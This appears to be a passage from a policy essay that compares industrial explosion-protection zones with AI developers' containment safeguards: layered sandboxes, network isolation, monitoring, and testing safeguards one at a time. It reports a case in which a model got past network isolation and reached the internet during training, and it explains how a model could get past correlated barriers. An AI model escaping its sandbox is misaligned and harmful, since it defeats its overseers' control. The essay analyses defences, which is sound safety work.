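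Exposure could therefore justify stricter rules for a public service, but low exposure is a poor reason to relax them for a very capable model, since the model that did most of the damage in July was never going to have customers. OpenAI avoids this mistake by requiring safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whatever the plans for its release.

### Two safeguards for the worst settings

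Equipment for Zone 0 can combine two independent types of protection, each good enough for Zone 1. Both companies have proposed something similar for their most dangerous work.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that every security objective needs multiple, overlapping and independent controls. For high-risk programs, it specifies two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole group of computers. Anthropic recommends that tests asking a model to try to escape from a sandbox ideally take place inside a second sandbox.

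These proposals are less strict than the rule for Zone 0, because a company can meet them with two weak layers. Anthropic's second sandbox is also only a recommendation.

Making layers independent is harder than adding more of them. Two network barriers may run similar software under the same administrators, so a single mistake could open both. Unlike a flame that gets through a scratched joint, a model that has learned to get past one barrier may also find the other easier to pass.

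Safeguards that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. In September, the network isolation failed but the monitoring did not, and staff were investigating while the training run was still going. This is only one case, and the monitor could act only after the model had reached the internet, so it would be a poor second safeguard against harm that takes less than 15 minutes.

A rule requiring two independent safeguards would matter most in tests of a model's full abilities, where developers switch the filters off. The developer would have to replace each safeguard it removed before starting the test. Testers could check the pair by disabling one safeguard at a time, with a harmless target, and seeing whether the other still stopped the model.
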